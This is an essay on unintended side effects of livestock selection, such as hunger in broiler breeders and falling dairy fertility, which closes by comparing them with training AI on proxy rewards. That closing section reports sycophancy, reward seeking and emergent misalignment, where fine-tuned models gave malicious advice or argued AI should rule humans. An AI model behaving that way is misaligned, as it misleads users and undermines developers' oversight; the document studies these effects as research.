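A large appetite suits a broiler that farmers will slaughter at six to eight weeks. Its parents, called broiler breeders, carry the same genes but have to stay healthy and fertile for 60 to 70 weeks. *Feeding Broiler Breeder Flocks in Relation to Bird Welfare Aspects*, by de Jong and van Krimpen, describes one comparison in which 40.4 percent of hens with unlimited feed died, compared with 5.6 percent of hens on a restricted ration. The free-fed hens also laid fewer eggs, and more of those eggs had soft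 shells or several yolks. Farmers therefore ration the parents, most severely while the birds are growing. Some farmers feed them only on alternate days, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies*.

An experiment with older strains shows that the need to ration feed grew. Researchers raised chickens of strains from four periods, giving some birds unlimited feed and restricting the rest to keep them at the weight breeding companies now recommend.

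| Strain | Ration, as a share of free intake | Weight at 22 weeks, as a share of free-fed birds |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 99% | 100% |
| 1978 | 57% | 61% |
| 1995 | 30% | 46% |
| 2015 | 25% | 38% |

The 1957 birds could eat almost as much as they liked and still meet the modern target. Every strain had the same target, so the increase in rationing reflects changes in the birds.

Van Emous, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of different feeding strategies on behavior and performance*, argue that such figures exaggerate the restriction. A free-fed bird soon becomes much heavier than a rationed bird of the same age, and so needs more feed. They prefer an estimate of 47 percent during rearing, which compares breeders with broilers of the same weight and allows for the energy in their diets.

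The two kinds of estimate can be reconciled. Savory, Maros and Rutter (1993), in *Assessment of Hunger in Growing Broiler Breeders*, had already compared free-fed and rationed birds by both age and weight, and found that the free-fed birds ate two to four times as much. A restriction of 47 percent leaves birds with about half of what they would eat, which is close to the lower end of that range.

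Savory and colleagues also tried to measure hunger by making hens work for food. They planned to find out how many hours without food would make a free-fed hen work as hard as a rationed one. The plan failed because hens on the commercial ration were 3.6 times as motivated as free-fed hens that had gone 72 hours without food. Hens on twice that ration were still 1.9 times as motivated. A second test, based on how fast the hens ate, gave a similar figure for the double ration but not for the commercial one, so the 3.6 is uncertain.

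Rationed birds also behave as if they are hungry. De Jong and van Krimpen report that eight-week-old birds spent about half of the observed time pecking at the empty feeder. They finished their daily meal in less than 15 minutes, whereas junglefowl spend 60 percent of their time eating and foraging. The physiological evidence is more mixed. Rationed birds have more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood, but this could be a metabolic effect of eating less, and studies of white blood cells have produced conflicting results on whether the birds are chronically stressed.

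Van Emous (2025) goes further in the Poultry World magazine article *Broiler breeders*, calling the evidence for chronic hunger "far from conclusive and very thin". Caution is reasonable partly because a bird with a weak sense of fullness may want food even when it has had enough. But the free-fed hens in the 1993 experiment had the same genes, so genes cannot explain why the rationed hens worked so much harder. The free-fed hens were also much heavier, and their body reserves may have made their need for food less urgent after three days without it. That could explain some of the difference, but it hardly suggests that the rationed birds were content.

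Filling the gut reduces some of these signs. In a 2024 trial by van Emous and colleagues, 3,200 young hens were raised to the same weight, some of them on a bulkier diet with up to 31 percent wheat straw, fed in two meals a day. The hens on the bulkier diet pecked less at objects and ate less from an unfamiliar feeder. This fits Barbato's finding that heavy birds eat until the gut is full. Bulkier feed does not remove the cause, which de Jong and van Krimpen trace mainly to breeding for efficient growth and breast meat. Slower-growing breeds need less rationing or none, according to *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*.

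Breeders could have foreseen the hunger. The Virginia group had published a paper on changes in appetite by 1966, and in about 1978 Roberts recommended rationing mice bred for growth because of their large appetites. A reader could infer from this that rationed animals would want much more food than they got, but no known publication said so before rationing became routine, which it had by 1983.

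This side effect has since been known and accepted. Savory and colleagues described the industry as caught in a "welfare dilemma", because feeding the birds more leads to poor fertility and health. Decuypere and colleagues (2006), in *Broiler breeders paradox*, similarly wrote that hens' welfare suffers under both free and restricted feeding. Both descriptions take the bird's growth potential as given, but breeders chose it and kept increasing it between 1978 and 2015.

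### Males that injure hens

Roosters normally dominate hens without attacking them. The campaign page *"Broiler Breeder" Chickens* quotes Ian Duncan, an animal welfare researcher at the University of Guelph in Canada, who wrote in 2001 that a new problem had emerged in the 1990s. A growing number of reports described broiler breeder males that were very aggressive towards hens, chasing them, forcing them to mate and sometimes killing them.

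Hunger was an obvious possible cause of male broiler breeders' aggression toward hens. Millman, Duncan and Widowski (2000), in *Male broiler breeder fowl display high levels of aggression toward females*, tested this with males from two broiler breeder strains and one laying strain. Half of the males were on restricted feed and the others ate freely. From 22 weeks of age, each pen held two males of the same strain and 20 broiler breeder hens. The broiler breeder males attacked and chased hens more than the laying-strain males did, forced more matings and courted very little. To the researchers' surprise, the free-fed males were more aggressive than those on restricted feed.

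*Science based paper on the impact of restricting feed in broiler chickens* cites a 1988 study by Mench in which rationed males were more aggressive, so the effect of feeding is unsettled. But hunger is not enough to cause the attacks. In a second experiment, reported in *Effect of male-to-male aggressiveness and feed-restriction during rearing on sexual behaviour*, Millman and Duncan (2000) found that laying-strain males did not attack hens even when reared on rationed feed.

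The gamecocks in that experiment, which breeders had selected for fighting, did not attack hens either. A breeder who worried that broiler males were becoming aggressive, and tested them by putting two males together, would not have learned whether they would attack hens. A recent search for genes may have the same problem. Lupu, Tăpăloagă and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressive Mating Behavior in Roosters*, are hopeful about the gene *SORCS2*, which researchers linked to aggression in 265 roosters of a Chinese breed. Those researchers scored aggression partly by counting fights, so selecting on the gene might produce calmer males without protecting hens.

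The difference between the strains is probably genetic, but these experiments do not show which kind of selection caused it. Lupu and colleagues describe two explanations that Duncan suggested. One is a correlated response, in which genes for a broad breast also make males aggressive or poor at courtship.

Breeders may also have selected for aggression by mistake while trying to improve fertility. Fertility in broiler breeder flocks declines late in the laying period, and breeders may have blamed this on males with too little sex drive. If so, they would have favoured males that approached hens quickly and directly. A male that courts properly sometimes backs away to let the hen come to him, so he would have looked less keen.

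Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other. Lupu and colleagues note that males from slow-growing broiler lines are also rough with hens, which is weak evidence against growth itself as the cause. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of broilers on farm* states that breeders select these males for frequent mating, which is consistent with the second explanation. It also reports that unwanted mating is often severe and affects most of the hens.

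The problem may be older than Duncan thought. Lupu and colleagues re-examined a study of hens that died in three broiler breeder flocks in 1976 and 1977. Of 542 carcasses, 56 had died of what the original researchers called cannibalism, and about 74 more of infected wounds. The wounds were mostly on the back of the head, the flanks and the thighs, where a male's beak and claws do damage during mating. If mating did cause these wounds, rough mating was contributing to deaths about fifteen years before anyone named the problem.

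Even so, this harm was a surprise, and no known publication predicted it. Geneticists knew that roosters inherit differences in aggressiveness and sex drive, but that gave them no reason to expect that selection for meat would make males aggressive towards hens. Farmers now trim the males' claws and spurs and keep fewer males per hen, but *Mating-Related Traumatic Lesions in Slow-Growing Broiler Breeder Hens* still describes the wounds as a recurring problem.

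### Less attentive sows

The clearest evidence that pigs' behaviour changed comes from the filmed sows in a 2014 paper by Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer. Pigs with the halothane allele could die after a fight or rough handling, but the cause was a fault in their muscles rather than a change in behaviour.

Researchers inseminated modern French Large White sows with semen from boars born in either 1977 or 1998, then bred within each group. Each line therefore got about half its genes from the boars of one period and half from the same modern sows. The difference between the lines captures only half of the genetic change between 1977 and 1998, so the researchers doubled that difference to estimate the full change.

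In the first six hours after they began giving birth, old-type sows spent more time rooting than modern-type sows. They also sat for longer with their first litter and stood for longer with their second. Modern-type sows were less active and paid less attention to their piglets, and Rauw's editorial in the 2016 collection links this to a higher risk of piglet death.

The method is good because both lines lived at the same time and gave birth in the same kind of crate. But the sample is small, with six-hour recordings of 23 births in the old-type line and 21 in the modern one. The modern boars also came from a population that had improved in both lean growth and litter size, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changed the sows. The loss of attention is more worrying than the lying still, which is not obviously bad, since piglets need to reach the udder and a sow that keeps getting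 up can crush them when she lies down again.

This change is best classed as a surprise. Resource allocation theory might have led a breeder to expect less active animals, but not sows that were less attentive to their young.

### Fearful turkeys

Nestor's turkeys, which died more often from infections after selection for weight, also seemed more fearful than the unselected controls. In the test, called tonic immobility, a person holds a bird down for a few seconds and lets go, and the bird may stay motionless, as it might in the grip of a predator. Rauw and colleagues report that the heavy birds went still after fewer attempts and stayed still for longer.

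Researchers usually take a longer period of immobility to mean more fear, but a very heavy turkey may also find it harder to get up. Records of how the two lines reacted to people or unfamiliar objects would help distinguish these explanations. If the heavy turkeys are more fearful, that too was a surprise, because nothing known about growth suggested that selecting for it would make birds more afraid.

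## How good was the forecasting record, and why were correct warnings not acted on?

Only two of the 16 harms below are rated "named in advance". The dates are approximate, and "none known" means no known publication specified the harm before it became common.

| Harm | Earliest specific warning | When the harm was common | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fertility in cows bred for milk | Philipsson, 1980 | Late 1980s to early 2000s | Named in advance, then known and accepted |
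| Later pregnancies in angular cows | Dadati, Kennedy and Burnside, 1986 | From the late 1980s | Named in advance |
| More disease in angular cows | None known before 1999 | By the 1990s | Derivable but not named |
| Hard calvings in double-muscled cattle | Ménissier, about 1978, when they were already visible | Before 1978 | Known and accepted |
| Lost pregnancies from Chief's APAF1 mutation | None known | 1980s and 1990s | Derivable but not named |
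| Embryo deaths from the Nordic Red deletion | None known | By 2014 | Surprise |
| Piglet deaths in large litters | None known | Late 1990s | Derivable but not named, then known and accepted |
| Stress deaths in lean pigs | None known | Early 1970s | Surprise, then known and accepted |
| Less attentive sows | None known | By 1998 | Surprise |
| Turkeys too heavy to mate | None known | By about 1980 | Known and accepted |
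| More fearful turkeys | None known | 1996, in one selected line | Surprise |
| Ascites in lowland broilers | None known | 1980s | Derivable but not named, then known and accepted |
| Sudden death in broilers | None known | By 1993 | Surprise |
| Woody breast and white striping | None known | From about 2010 | Derivable but not named |
| Hunger in broiler breeders | None known | By 1983 | Derivable but not named, then known and accepted |
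| Broiler males that injure hens | None known | 1990s | Surprise |

Both successful warnings concern late pregnancies in dairy cows, so they are hardly independent. In both cases, researchers already had calving records and could estimate genetic correlations from them. For six other harms, the theory or the facts had been published, but nobody put them together. With at least seven of the harms, breeders kept selecting after they could see the damage, so better forecasts alone might not have prevented those.

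A list like this cannot measure how accurate the forecasts were, because it includes only harms that happened. Somebody who had predicted damage to every trait would have a perfect score. A fair count must also include the predictions that failed.

### Limits that never arrived

The clearest false alarms were forecasts that production would stop rising. Clayton was wrong about turkeys and probably about laying hens. King describes the evidence on hens in the chapter *Genetic Exhaustion in Single-Purpose Breeds* (about 1980). Between 1958 and 1973, the output of commercial hens in standard trials stayed steady, while the egg mass of an unselected control strain fell by about 12 percent. Clayton inferred that the control strain had deteriorated and that commercial breeders were making no progress. But in 1976, Dickerson and Mather showed that changes in how the trials were run had lowered output.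 If those changes explain the whole fall, commercial hens must have improved genetically by about 14 percent to maintain their output.

In 1976, Ferguson raised a similar concern about sheep, suggesting that selection for wool in Australian Merinos might have reached its limit. Four years later, McGuirk reviewed five selection experiments and found that fleece weights were still increasing in all of them.

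Theory already gave reasons to doubt that commercial breeders would soon run out of genetic variation. In 1960, Alan Robertson showed that when many genes each have a small effect, a population takes about 1.4N generations to get halfway to the limit of its response to selection, where N is the effective population size. King reports that inbreeding in many livestock breeds rose by about 0.5 percent per generation, which implies an N of 100 and a halfway point at 140 generations. Mouse experiments suggested a faster rate, nearer 0.5N, or 50 generations. Even at that rate, dairy cows with a five-year generation would take 250 years to get halfway. A laboratory line with an N of 20 gets halfway in only 10 to 28 generations, which helps explain why small experiments reached plateaus that commercial herds did not.

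Later evidence supports the longer estimates. In Poultry World, the geneticist Michèle Tixier-Boichard describes quail that were still responding late in a 97-generation selection experiment, and chickens that showed no upper limit on body weight after 54 generations. In the commercial broiler line that Sosa-Madrid and colleagues followed for 23 years, genetic variance in body weight was about 13 percent higher at the end than at the start. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* makes a newer forecast about broilers' energy use that may still prove right.

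### Health warnings that later evidence did not support

The evidence linking milk yield to some diseases was also inconsistent. Rauw and colleagues list ten estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and mastitis, and nine are positive. For milk fever, a shortage of calcium around calving, the estimates range from −0.67 to 0.33, and for retained placenta they are −0.43 and 0.26. These estimates justified a warning about mastitis, but not a confident warning about milk fever or retained placenta.

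One experiment shows how a false alarm could arise. Shanks and colleagues reported in 1978 that 20 percent of cows with high genetic potential for milk had digestive disorders, compared with 11 percent of cows with low potential. The researchers then assigned these cows at random to bulls with high or low merit for milk. After six and a half years, the two resulting lines did not differ in digestive disorders.

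Resource allocation theory has produced another doubtful warning. It implies that selection for feed efficiency should leave animals less energy for maintaining their bodies, which would harm their health or later reproduction. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* (Douhard, Douhard and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in livestock and laboratory animals. More efficient lines did use less energy for maintenance, but the review concludes that their survival and later reproduction did not suffer.

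The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Two pig experiments found larger litters in the more efficient line, but four mouse experiments found larger litters or faster-growing young in the lines that ate more. Eight comparisons of responses to infection or similar challenges showed no clear link with maintenance. The theory therefore gives breeders a reason to check for harm but little basis for predicting it.

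### Did DNA tools speed up the harms?

In 1998, Rauw and colleagues forecast that DNA technology would speed up the harms, but only if breeders continued to select for production alone. That condition makes the forecast harder to judge. The United States did not meet it, because its national index already included longevity and fertility when official genomic evaluations began there in 2009.

García-Ruiz and colleagues calculated in 2016 that genomic selection had as much as doubled yearly genetic gains in production in American Holsteins, and as much as quadrupled gains in traits with low heritability, such as fertility. The difference makes sense because DNA data draw on the records of many other cows, which helps most when a cow's own record is a poor guide to her genes. Rauw and colleagues had feared that such tools could speed up the harm from selective breeding, but breeders could also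 use them to repair it faster.

Other figures are less encouraging. Genetic merit for fertility has been roughly level in Holstein cows born since 2010, and it was still falling in American Jerseys born in 2019. The estimates depend on how geneticists calculate fertility. The old American formula assumed that all farmers wait equally long after calving before inseminating a cow, so cows looked less fertile on farms that deliberately waited longer. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes a revision that uses each herd's own waiting period. According to The Bullvine's *The $8,000–$20,000 VWP Error*, the revision raises the average pregnancy-rate evaluation of Holstein bulls with DNA data from −0.60 to +0.67.

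One harm, inbreeding, did speed up. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* puts average inbreeding at 0.12 for North American Holsteins born in 2011 and 0.15 for those born in 2016. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *2025 Genetic Base Change* reports that the rate of inbreeding has increased since then, and Brito, Bedere and Douhard (2021) call the loss of genetic diversity "alarming". But rising inbreeding does not confirm the 1998 forecast, which was about antagonism between production and health.

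### How to score a warning

A warning that selection will harm some unspecified trait is almost certain to prove right eventually. If selection for production could affect 20 traits, each with an independent 10 percent chance of becoming noticeably worse within 20 years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If fertility is the trait that declines, a later reader can easily mistake the general warning for a prediction about fertility.

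Hindsight can also make the cause look simpler than it was. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* repeats the proposal that selection for yield but not fertility was the major cause of the American decline, but VanRaden and colleagues attributed only about 40 percent of the change to genetics. A forecaster who blamed selection therefore deserves credit for only that part of the decline.

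A fair score compares the forecaster's probability, p, with the base rate, b, which is the probability that a well-informed person with no special insight would have given at the time:

score = log₂(p / b) if the event happens

score = log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − b)] if it does not

A forecaster who repeats the common view scores zero. Stating an honest probability gives the best expected score, so warning indiscriminately lowers it. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten harms with a base rate of 0.1. If only one of them happens, the forecaster scores about −8.

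Old warnings rarely included probabilities, so the values of p below are guesses from the wording, and the base rates are guesses too.

| Event | p | b | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection harms some part of fitness (the general warning) | 0.95 | 0.88 | Yes | +0.1 |
| Dairy fertility falls unless breeders select for it (Philipsson, 1980) | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes | +2.0 |
| Each extra 1,000 kg of milk adds 5 to 10 days open (the 1983 estimate) | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes, about 9 days | +2.6 |
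| Turkeys stop getting much heavier (Clayton, 1971) | 0.70 | 0.30 | No | −1.2 |
| Selection for milk worsens other traits (Norman and Powell, 1998, who called this a misconception) | 0.20 | 0.50 | Yes | −1.3 |
| DNA tools speed up the harms if breeders select only for production (Rauw and colleagues, 1998) | – | – | Condition not met | None |

The general warning could have scored at most 0.2, even if stated with certainty. The specific warnings score well across a wide range of guesses at the base rate, since halving the base rate adds one point to a correct forecast. The rule also needs a deadline, because without one a forecaster can always say that the harm is still to come.

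### Why breeders did not act

For several harms, breeders had no records to act on. Broiler companies began measuring blood oxygen and feeling birds' breasts for hardness only after the related diseases had appeared. But missing records do not explain the delay in addressing dairy fertility, because American herds had been recording calvings for decades.

Difficult calvings are an even clearer case. Kent Weigel, a dairy scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote on eXtension, an American farm-advice website, that for more than 20 years farmers had been able to look up which bulls sired hard-to-deliver calves, yet breeders had made little genetic progress on the problem. Farmers protected young cows by mating them to bulls that sired small calves, and used the other bulls on older cows. This made sense for each farm but left the genes for large calves in the breed. Some breeders deliberately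 chose bulls that sired large calves, because large calves tend to grow into heifers that win prizes at shows.

Conflicting estimates gave breeders a reason to wait. At about the time of Philipsson's warning, King called the genetic relationship between milk yield and fertility "still far from clear" and advised recording fertility nationally, as Norway was doing, or comparing high- and low-yielding cows in experimental herds. King also thought permanent damage unlikely, because cattle generations are long and farmers can freeze semen and embryos.

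Uncertainty about the size of the correlation was a poor reason to leave fertility out of the index, although more data would have helped. In the example herd, suppose the true correlation between milk and days open was equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.65. Because the correlated response is proportional to the correlation, the expected loss is 2.9 days per generation, the same as if breeders knew the correlation to be 0.40. Waiting for the studies to agree meant giving fertility a weight of zero in the meantime.

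The history of the American index shows how long that lasted. The table is based on Weigel's figures. It gives each group's percentage of the total weight, regardless of whether breeders wanted more or less of the trait.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Longevity | Udder health (cell score) | Udder shape, feet and size | Fertility | Calving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
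| 1984 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 62 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 2006 | 48 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The 1984 index gave fertility no weight, so two bulls with equal production looked equally good even if the daughters of one took a month longer to conceive. Adding fertility changed the index little at first. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the new index and the old one among recently tested bulls. Part of the weight given to fertility came from longevity, and selection for longevity had already been protecting fertility indirectly.

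Other countries made different choices. The Canadian Dairy Network's *Breeding Objectives in Different Countries*, from about 2004, summarises a survey by the geneticist Filippo Miglior. Production had an average weight of 59 percent, ranging from 34 percent in Denmark to 80 percent in Israel. Canada, Spain, Britain, Italy and Japan still gave fertility no weight. Ten years earlier, six countries had selected for production alone, while Denmark had given it a weight of only 30 percent. Danish breeders had access to the same scientific journals as breeders elsewhere, so a lack of published warnings cannot explain the difference.

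Even an accurate price for a side effect may be too low to change what breeders do. Suppose that one generation of selection adds 300 kg of milk per lactation, worth $30 after the cost of feed, but also adds 2.9 days open, which cost $2 each. The farmer gains $30 and loses about $6. An index with both prices would favour bulls that were good for both traits, but the farmer would still want more milk. Similarly, Shanks and colleagues reported in 1978 that high-yielding cows cost more in veterinary care but still made more money. When the harm falls mostly on the animal, as with hunger in broiler breeders, the price to the farmer may be close to zero.

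Farmers also saw the gain before the harm. The extra milk appeared in a cow's first lactation, but the drift in days open was too small to notice from one year to the next. A breeding company that gave up some production to prevent a distant harm risked losing customers to one that did not. Tixier-Boichard argued in Poultry World that poultry breeding companies were simply meeting demand from farmers, who were unaware of the problems. In the Netherlands, pressure for change came from shoppers. After a campaign by the animal welfare group Wakker Dier, broilers growing by less than 50 g a day had taken more than half of the market by 2018.

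## What does the record suggest about training AI on a proxy?

Until 1994, the American dairy index ranked bulls on production alone, so every other trait could drift. AI developers also rank candidates by an incomplete score, and some researchers now study the side effects with equations from evolutionary biology.

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then make it more useful through post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this: imitating example answers, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

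In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. For open-ended questions, it is usually another model that estimates which answer people would prefer. The reward is a proxy in both cases, because a correct result can come from a lucky guess and people can like an answer that is false.

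### What happens to the traits a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete score can do. In its mathematical model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. A machine keeps changing the world to raise a score that omits at least one attribute.

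If this process converges, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score counts, so the process would not have converged.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose, with made-up starting values, that revenue and engagement are at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement will push each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. On the way, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, and anyone who checked then would conclude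 that maximising revenue plus engagement worked well. The total then falls to 14.1.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and gains in other attributes must not be able to compensate for it indefinitely. (Formally, for any level of overall value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set.) Under these conditions, fully optimising the score will push overall value below any given level.

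The theorem is similar to resource allocation theory and shares its main weakness, which is the assumption that all the attributes compete for one budget. Livestock selected for feed efficiency did not consistently lose health or fertility. The theorem also gives no time scale. Because a cow must calve before she gives milk, dairy breeders could not have driven fertility to zero even if they had ignored it. The theorem's result is most worrying where the score does not depend on the omitted trait at all.

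A small error in the score can be enough to lead an AI away from the real goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching the real goal, but then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If each round takes 100 steps, the agent averages M/100 per step. If the designer also gives M/20 per step for staying at an intermediate stage, the agent earns five times as much by staying there as by reaching the goal. Danish pig breeders made a milder version of this mistake when they selected for the number of piglets born, which is only a means to increasing the number weaned.

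Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the score at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. In their model, this benefits the person even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine. American dairy breeders eventually did much the same with their index. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the result with work on a different remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises. For a breeder, that would mean a lower selection intensity.

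### The breeder's formula in a language model

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting on it.

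An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Reward seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the tasks are varied enough. Presumably this is because training strengthens a general strategy on every task, but a specialised trick only on the kind of task it suits.

Breeders ask the same question about correlated responses, and the mathematics can be almost identical. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population and each training update as a round of selection. They derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average:

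ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of the trait in one answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in s for a given answer. It is zero for any trait a reader could judge from the text, because the same answer is, for example, equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

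Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 30 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones flatter the user. Overall, 25 percent of answers are flattering. An update then raises the share of correct answers to 60 percent, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 percent, although nobody rewarded flattery.

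If each answer's probability changes in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average, the first term becomes i × r × σ, where i is the gain in average reward in standard deviations, r is the correlation between reward and trait, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. This is the correlated-response formula with both heritabilities set to 1, because training can make the same answer more likely, word for word, with nothing lost in inheritance.

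In a real network, however, training on one answer also affects others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in one answer's probability also depends on the rewards of other answers, weighted by how strongly training on one affects the other. This is a little like genetic linkage, since an answer can become more common because related answers were rewarded. The equation still resembles the replicator equation, in which types that do better than average increase. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), standard learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps become very small.

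Soubki and colleagues tested their version on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

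When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint. When only 10 or 25 percent were right, or there were no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess. The models had therefore learned to follow hints when doing so helped them earn the reward, much as dairy judges favoured angular cows because angularity was a fair guide to milk yield. The term "hitchhiking" does not quite fit here, because following the hint was itself a way to earn the reward.

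The covariance calculation matched the final change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint always determines the answer. But it requires the model from both before and after each update, so it explains a change that has already happened and cannot forecast one, as Soubki and colleagues say.

In another experiment, which comes closer to forecasting, they picked 15 internal features of a larger model before training it on school maths problems. The features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. These changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while the model's answers kept improving. The starting correlations generally predicted the direction of change but not its size.

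### Narrow training, broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a side effect they had found by accident, which they called "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or argued that AI should rule over humans. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the rate of such answers at about 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1.

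The model's broad maliciousness seems to have depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied, not on the code alone. Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly malicious when the user in the examples explained that the code was for a computer security class.

By the standards used for livestock, emergent misalignment was a surprise. Before publishing, Betley's group gave researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, but complying with bad requests is quite different from producing malicious responses unprompted.

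Researchers have since found the effect in many other settings. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites cases that came from reinforcement learning in a company's production training, and even from rewards with no harmful content.

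The mechanism looks more like the single halothane gene in pigs than the many genes of small effect behind litter size. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In an experiment the survey describes, adding one such direction to a normal 14-billion-parameter model made up to half of its answers misaligned. Removing the direction from fine-tuned models removed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that such narrow training has broad effects because general misconduct is easier to learn than misconduct confined to one subject.

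A harm with a single cause should be easier to remove once somebody has found that cause, as with the halothane allele. In the Llama experiment, however, steering the model towards honesty reduced misaligned answers only to between 21 and 24 percent.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. The chatbot praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of its mistakes in early May.

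The company had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a trait to a selection index similarly weakens selection on the traits already in it.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good results from the tests and the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

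Published warnings were easy to find. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had reported that larger models more often repeated users' views back to them, and that training on human preferences did not remove this behavior. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. It also found that both people and models trained to predict human preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models already ruled out flattery. The harm was named in advance, since these warnings specified the kind of system, the trait, the direction of change and the cause.

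OpenAI's case resembles the decline in dairy fertility. In both, the people in charge had been warned about a trait but gave it no weight in their decision, and the figures for what they did measure were favourable. However, OpenAI trusted its numbers over testers who sensed a problem that nobody had measured, which is the opposite of the mistake dairy judges made when they trusted their eyes despite having good milk records.

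### Forecasting side effects from the training data

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, offered something closer to a breeder's forecast. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it. The average difference in its internal activity between the two cases gave them a direction, which they called a persona vector. They found these vectors for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make up facts.

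They then fine-tuned two small open models on a range of data sets. The shift along a trait's vector during training correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, accounting for 58 to 94 percent of the variation between the trained models. Shifts along other traits' vectors also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, which suggests that the traits tended to rise and fall together.

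Those figures come from already trained models. To predict side effects before training, Chen and colleagues compared the answers in a data set with the answers the model would have given on its own. The further the data set's answers lay along a trait's vector, the more of that trait the model tended to acquire. This comparison could flag data that looked harmless to a human reader or another AI model.

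However, many of the data sets were designed to produce the traits, and such extreme examples make high correlations easier to get. The method also works only for a trait that somebody has thought to name. A developer in 2024 could have used it to screen for sycophancy, but would have had little reason to screen a set of programming exercises for malice. Breeders had the same difficulty with diseases that no animal had yet developed.

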